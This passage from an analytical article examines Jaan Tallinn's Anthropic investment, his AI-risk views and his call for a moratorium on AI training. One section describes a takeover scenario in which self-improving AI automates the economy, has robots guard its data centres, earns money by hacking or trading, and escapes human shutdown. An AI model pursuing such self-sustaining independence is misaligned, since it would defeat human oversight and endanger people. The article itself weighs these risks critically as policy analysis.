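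But investors value Anthropic at over a trillion dollars because of the growth they expect, not its existing models. Gerry Tsoukalas, a professor at Oxford's Saïd Business School, told Cameron that the company must grow into a valuation that "assumes it wins at absolutely everything". It has also committed to spending hundreds of billions of dollars on computing power. A halt to training would probably hurt the company badly, or at least its stock market value. The evidence so far gives little support to the charge that money has distorted Tallinn's views.

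### Did he make the race worse?

This is the more serious charge, and Tallinn raised it himself when he spoke of proliferation. Anthropic is now a leading lab that OpenAI and Google have to keep up with, and by Tallinn's reasoning none of the three can slow down alone.

The usual reply is that Anthropic would have found the money elsewhere. That is quite likely, since Amodei was already well known and other rich people were interested, including Moskovitz, who also invested early. But this reply undermines the original argument for investing, because if other money was readily available, Tallinn's did little to start a new competitor or to keep careless money out for long. In early 2023 Google alone invested $300 million, more than twice the entire first round. The listing eventually raised about $93.5 billion, over 750 times as much as that round.

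The best defence of the displacement idea is that patient investors in the first round may have made it easier for Anthropic's founders to keep control of the company. The founders still have a majority of the votes, which is rare for people who own so little of a company. However, nobody has shown that Tallinn's terms had this effect, and it would be good only if the founders use their votes for safety.

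His reputation may also have mattered more than his money. He told Hsu that AI leaders who take the risks seriously find it easier to attract talented staff, many of whom know that AI could get out of hand. He suspects that Mark Zuckerberg had to offer researchers billions partly because Meta seemed dismissive of the risks. By the same logic, backing from a well-known safety donor would have helped Anthropic recruit, which makes it harder for him to argue that any other investor would have done just as well.

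### Do his grantees hold back?

An organisation that relies on Tallinn's grants might hesitate to criticise a company he partly owns. His giving now also depends on Anthropic's share price, so a grantee could have a reason to soften its criticism of the company even if Tallinn never raised the subject.

The groups he funds don't look especially timid. One of them, PauseAI Global, wants to stop the work that Anthropic does. Another, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he has supported for well over a decade, wants an international treaty against the race to build more powerful AI. He also leaves most funding choices to his recommenders.

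But these are the boldest groups, and their whole purpose is to oppose the labs. The worry applies more to researchers who depend on good relations with both Tallinn and Anthropic, and who might soften their criticism or choose another subject. Such restraint leaves no trace, so the lack of known cases is only mildly reassuring. A record of what happened to the funding of grantees who published criticism of Anthropic would be better evidence.

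### Is it better to have him inside?

Tallinn sees himself as trying to catalyse good things, and he says he has pretty good relationships with the leaders of the top AI companies. Sam Altman of OpenAI seems to be an exception, since Tallinn hadn't spoken to him for about two years when he talked to Hsu. OpenAI is also the lab he never invested in. This is thin evidence, but it suggests investing helped him get and keep access.

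His access doesn't guarantee influence, and he doesn't appear to be forceful. He told Hsu that he finds it easy to stay friends with people whose work frightens him, because only the reasoning part of his mind is alarmed, while his intuition is "kind of clueless" about AI risk. Some of his friends think he would be more effective if he felt more alarm, and he admits they are probably right.

The claim that Anthropic is a safer developer than its competitors is better supported. Anthropic did delay Claude and Mythos, and Tallinn hopes that restraint at one company will take some pressure off the others. Moskovitz, who also invested to promote safety, is less comfortable. According to the article Jacobine quotes, he has said publicly that both AI and Anthropic are advancing too quickly for society to control. The listing has since given Anthropic much more money to keep advancing.

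The last argument for the investment is that the profits can pay for safety work, and it has become much stronger. Tallinn estimates that the world spends at most $1 billion a year on AI safety, against roughly $1 trillion on AI infrastructure. At the price on the first day, his Anthropic shares could cover that safety budget for about 18 years. Giving away 1% of the stake each year would provide $183 million annually, more than three times what he gave in 2024.

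So far this is only a possibility, and more money won't automatically do good. Tallinn says that much of AI safety researchers' technical work has also helped companies build more capable systems, and that it's far easier to be sure of having an effect than to know whether it's good.

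## What does he think will happen, and what does he want done?

Tallinn's main fear is self-sustaining AI, his term for AI that can maintain and extend its own infrastructure without human help. When he explained it to Hsu in April 2026, he first said that nobody knows how the future will unfold and that detailed scenarios rarely come true, because each added detail is one more thing that has to happen. He thinks the scenario he then described is probably not very likely either, but people find it easy to follow.

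### How people could become unnecessary

The scenario begins with competition between the labs. AI already helps write the software for training new models, and Tallinn has heard that it increasingly helps design chips. A lab that uses its current model to build the next one gains on its rivals, so they all do it. This is already a form of recursive self-improvement. Tallinn compares it to an epidemic, in which more viruses cause more infections, which produce more viruses. For now the loop depends on slow processes such as chip manufacturing, but it could become much faster if software in a data centre began to improve itself directly.

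He suggests that people who can't imagine a self-improving AI should imagine a self-improving company. It automates one job after another, eventually including the chief executive's. Nobody works there any more, but the company goes on developing AI.

The wider economy then turns towards serving AI. Robots build and guard the data centres, so human police and armies can no longer enforce human laws there. As people lose their jobs, businesses have less reason to care about them and more reason to replace the remaining workers. Data centres begin to outcompete farms for land. In this scenario, people could starve even if no machine set out to harm them.

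Tallinn responds to the usual answer, that somebody would pull the plug, by comparing AI to COVID. He says "we kind of pulled the plug on COVID", and the virus is still around because it spreads without anyone's help. People can still switch AI off today because it can't yet build or maintain what it runs on.

Another hope is that AI would need people as trading partners. Tallinn answers that humans don't trade with ants or rabbits, because they can get what they need without them. Even a partner who is worse at everything can gain from trade, as an economist might object, but this doesn't guarantee the weaker partner an income to live on, and it assumes that the stronger one won't simply take the land.

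Tallinn allows that an AI might instead become self-sustaining without passing through the economy, as COVID did. He also allows that there might first be a system that can barely sustain itself or do massive damage, but is tempted to try. He didn't say what would follow, but a failed attempt could alarm governments while they still had time to act.

He expects all this to take years rather than decades, though he isn't 90% sure of any particular claim. For dates, he mostly defers to "AI 2027", a forecast scenario whose makers he has funded. He avoids giving a probability of disaster because he doesn't want to create a self-fulfilling prophecy. The closest he came was saying that if he gave up this work and spent his time dancing, humanity would be "80% doomed or something".

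### The weak steps

Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue against this kind of forecast in their well-known essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that powerful technologies take decades to spread because organisations, laws and habits change slowly and companies are cautious where mistakes are dangerous. They expect people to stay in control and much of human work to become supervising AI.

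Their objection is strongest against the step from an automated company to an automated economy. A company can automate its programming quickly, but a data centre also needs copper, transformers, cooling and chips, which come through long supply chains. Tallinn himself told Hsu that the war in Iran had disrupted energy supplies and data centre construction in the Middle East, which supports the view that the industry still needs a great deal from people.

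The best reply is that an AI wouldn't have to run the mines and factories itself. Tallinn thinks a less capable system could make money, for instance by hacking or trading, and order what it needs. People would keep the supply chain going because somebody paid them to. Governments could cut such a system off, but they would have to find it first and agree to act. This makes loss of control plausible before full automation, but it doesn't make extinction within a few years likely. On that point, Narayanan and Kapoor have the stronger argument.

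Diminishing returns are the other weak point. Suppose a lab takes 12 months to build its first new generation of AI, and each generation makes the work go one and a half times as fast. The next takes 8 months, the one after that a little over 5, and the lab completes five generations in about 31 months instead of 60. But if each generation also requires one and a half times as much work as the last, every generation still takes 12 months.

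Research often does get harder. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues calculated in 2020 that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Chips still kept improving because the industry hired those researchers. AI companies can add researchers much faster by running more copies of a model, as long as they have the computing power. So nobody can know in advance whether progress will speed up. Tallinn is betting that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, will be enough, since he sees no sign of its progress stopping.

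He is also pessimistic because, by his estimate, spending on AI exceeds spending on AI safety by more than 1,000 to 1. The ratio overstates the difference in effort, because the larger sum includes buildings, chips and electricity that also serve ordinary customers, while safety spending mostly pays for people's time. Tallinn admits that it's hard to say what counts as safety work. But even if his estimate is ten times too high, spending on AI is still more than 100 times spending on safety.

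### Four players

If Tallinn turned the world situation into a tabletop game, its four players would be the AI companies, the US government, the Chinese government and everyone else.

He thinks the companies have little choice, because they must keep releasing better models to attract revenue and investment. He was encouraged that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind both called for some kind of slowdown at Davos in January 2026. A company that wants to slow down but can't do it alone has a reason to welcome rules that bind everyone.

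The US government is the most powerful player, and Tallinn considers it deeply conflicted because much of its economic and competitive advantage comes from these companies. A later example came in September 2026, when President Trump dismissed warnings that AI threatens humanity, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Dismisses AI Doomsday Warnings as a Hoax* (2026). Yet his administration also blocked the release of an Anthropic model.

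Tallinn calls China the joker in the game. Its government says "very reasonable and adult" things about AI, but he can't tell what lies behind them. Hsu, who had just visited researchers in Beijing and Shenzhen, found them less preoccupied with superintelligence than Americans. He also thought that China's leaders, if convinced of the danger, would find it easier to restrain their companies, since everyone there expects the state to regulate. Tallinn therefore doesn't count Chinese AI companies as a separate player.

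The rest of the world has most of the people and resources, but Tallinn says it is "asleep at the wheel". He thinks the situation would change quickly if other countries became as alert to AI as Denmark was when the United States threatened to annex Greenland. Sebastian Mallaby, who wrote a book about Google DeepMind, also wants regulation soon but is less hopeful that other countries can act independently. Mallaby expects Europe to have to follow America's lead, according to *We are at a moment of peril with AI* (Higgins, 2026).

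### From researchers to voters

Tallinn's strategy has changed with his view of who matters. He started about seventeen years before the interview by supporting a few small research groups and trying to make AI safety respectable, especially in universities. Later he and FLI tried to persuade legislators to set rules for AI, as they do for other industries. This "hasn't gone far with this US administration", he told Hsu, so he now wants to create public demand for rules, which would make it easier for politicians to act.

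The difficulty is that people dislike AI but don't think about it much. Tallinn says people in the West typically call AI bad when asked about it, but don't mention it when asked what is bad. He values public demonstrations for this reason. He even thinks OpenClaw, a freely available AI agent, is good on balance, because it shows people what the latest models can do. He says the risks would mostly exist without it, but nobody would see them. He also wants a broader range of people in the movement, since those who chose to worry about such an abstract danger aren't very typical.

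Campaigners disagree about whether to talk about extinction or about nearer harms that more people understand, such as job losses. Tallinn says campaigners should "just say what you're actually worried about", though he admits that the other problems also need attention. His reason is that laws protecting jobs might do nothing to stop AI from escaping control, so a campaign could win on jobs and still fail at its real purpose. But many people find extinction hard to believe, so a movement that insists on it may stay small.

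Some people in the industry don't regard human extinction as a disaster. Tallinn guesses that 10% to 15% of people at the big labs would be content for AI to replace humanity. One fairly well-known researcher told him not to worry, because humans are a "disposable species". Tallinn thinks a grand future has to be good by human standards, and he distrusts lofty abstractions because he grew up in the Soviet Union.

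### Two letters in 2023

The Future of Life Institute (FLI)'s open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023, asked all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and include every key developer. If the labs didn't agree quickly, governments were to "step in and institute a moratorium". FLI's staff wrote the letter with advice from AI scientists including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and it has collected 31,810 signatures. FLI had to check the list because pranksters added false names early on.

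The same objections arose then as now, and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) answered them within days in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). It answered the charge of hype by saying that it might be wrong about how soon very powerful AI would arrive, but that the consequences would be profound if it was right. It answered the worry that other countries would catch up by saying that six months was too short for that. This second answer may have been right in 2023, but it doesn't support the halt with no fixed end that Tallinn now wants.

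Tallinn told Hsu that FLI debated the deadline internally and chose six months partly so that everyone could see that no pause was feasible without government intervention. The letter's demand for a government moratorium supports this account. But FLI also said at the time that it hoped the companies would use the pause to coordinate, so showing the need for governments wasn't the letter's only purpose.

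No lab paused, and the letter had no effect on the industry's pace, according to The Decoder's *The AI pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*.

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, on whose board Tallinn sits, published a much less demanding statement, a single sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war. The Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio, two of the most prominent AI scientists, among the signatories, along with Sam Altman of OpenAI and Hassabis.

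The heads of labs could sign the sentence because it didn't commit them to doing anything, and their companies went on racing to build the technology. Their signatures still helped Tallinn's cause by making it harder to call extinction a fringe worry.

### The superintelligence statement of 2025

On 22 October 2025 FLI went further and called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely and controllably, and the public strongly supported it being built. More than 700 scientists, politicians and celebrities had signed by the day of release, according to SpaceDaily's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025). More than 134,000 people have now signed.

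The list was unusually broad. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) names Hinton, Bengio, Prince Harry, the right-wing commentator Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. FLI also published a poll in which 64% of Americans wanted no superintelligence until scientists agreed it was safe, and only 5% supported unregulated development. FLI's president, Max Tegmark, concluded that 95% "don't want a race to superintelligence". This overstates the result, because people who favour some regulation, or have no opinion, may still want their country to build it first.

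Signatories disagreed about what they had signed. Russell said it wasn't a ban in the usual sense, only a demand for adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, called it an unequivocal call for a global ban. The text allows both readings because it sets conditions for lifting the ban but doesn't say who would judge whether they had been met.

The introduction to the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* lists economic obsolescence, lost freedoms and national security before extinction. That order probably helped bring in so many different people, but it's close to the approach Tallinn argues against. In February 2026 FLI followed the statement with a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI laws in the United States, which fits his turn to public opinion better. The labs have kept developing more powerful models.

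### The BBC interview

Tallinn made his strongest demand on the BBC programme *Sunday with Laura Kuenssberg*, where he asked governments for a moratorium on training new AI models. The BBC released a clip on 5 December 2026 and the full interview the next day. He said AI capabilities were growing exponentially because AI was helping to build more AI, and "that process needs to stop", as Dina reported. Existing models could stay in use while governments and researchers developed better safeguards and studied the risks of more advanced systems, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic investor warns AI could cause human extinction within years* (2026). He had already told Hsu in April that a good future would be one where people slow down a lot and adopt the AI tools they already have.

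Tallinn made headlines by forecasting extinction "in the next few years" if governments don't act to keep AI under human control. IBTimes' *Control AI Or Risk 'Extinction In The Next Few Years'* (2026) included that condition, but some coverage dropped it, including an opinion piece sympathetic to him, *Who'll Fight for Us Fleshbags in a World of Super-Powerful AI?* (Methven, 2026). Even with the condition, he sounded more certain than he had in April, when he stressed how unsure he was about dates.

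The British business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, appeared on the same programme and rejected a new law to slow or regulate frontier AI. He said no single country could pass one, and that Britain might lose access to the best models if it tried (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). Elsewhere that day he called the fears "hyperbolic" and said a pause was impossible, partly because the leading companies are American. Liam Byrne, an MP from Reynolds's party, disagreed and said Parliament could still set terms for AI sold in Britain.

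Reynolds has a point about Britain acting alone. His argument is weaker against Tallinn's claim about the rest of the world, that many countries acting together would have bargaining power none has individually. If every government waits because it can't succeed by itself, they won't find out whether they could succeed together.

Other people who share some of Tallinn's worries have also not called for a moratorium. Blaise Metreweli, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service MI6, warned a day earlier that recursive self-improvement was imminent. But Methven reported that she considered legislation too slow and preferred a moral framework that states and companies would design together. Amodei wants stronger oversight without an outright halt.

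### Could anyone enforce it?

Tallinn expects listeners to object, "But China". He agrees that a halt needs international coordination, but says the Chinese have said they are open to it, so nobody should assume it's impossible. This is a good argument for starting talks, but it isn't enough to justify an American halt without China. Since Tallinn admits he can't tell what Chinese officials really think, an agreement would need a way to check that both sides kept it.

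Checking would be hard because, as Hsu pointed out, outsiders can't easily audit what a data centre is computing. In 2023 FLI suggested limiting the computation used in training, which most researchers then considered a good guide to a model's power. But Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, has said that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train. A cap at that level would have allowed most of them.

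Kaplan also criticised limits based only on pretraining loss, which measures how well a raw model predicts text (lower is better). It doesn't measure what the model learns afterwards in reinforcement learning, which teaches skills such as coding. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model, about 0.876 against 0.902, although o3 was the stronger reasoner. Kaplan argued that a cap on loss alone would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which may be riskier. He works for a company that any limit would restrict, but the problem is real. Tallinn's moratorium would have to cover further training of existing models as well as new ones, or labs could keep improving the models they have.

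A halt could also lead to a large jump in AI capabilities once it ended, if companies kept buying chips and researchers kept finding better methods in the meantime. Governments would need to use the time to make AI safer, or they would only postpone the danger.

When an interviewer asked Tallinn about the international treaty that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposes, he said that the main thing missing was a realisation of how much trouble everyone is in, and that treaties would be easier to agree once countries understood this. He is probably right that political will has to come first, but inspectors would still need a way to find out what is running in a data centre.

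Tallinn cites human cloning and nuclear weapons as evidence that people can hold back a profitable or powerful technology. Companies could have made money from cloning people, but society decided against it. He concedes that cloning was in some ways an easier case than AI. It never had a trillion-dollar industry behind it, and no government thought it would lose a war if it didn't clone people.

Nuclear weapons are the better comparison, because states badly wanted them. Tallinn says the world muddled through because people worked hard to stop them from spreading. Like his moratorium, the nuclear agreements let the leading powers keep what they already had. The most advanced AI chips come from very few factories, so governments have a physical input to control, as they do with uranium. However, a finished model is a file that anyone can copy. Several more countries also built nuclear weapons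 despite the agreements. Those agreements came after Hiroshima and Nagasaki, whereas Tallinn is asking people to accept limits on AI before anything comparable has happened.
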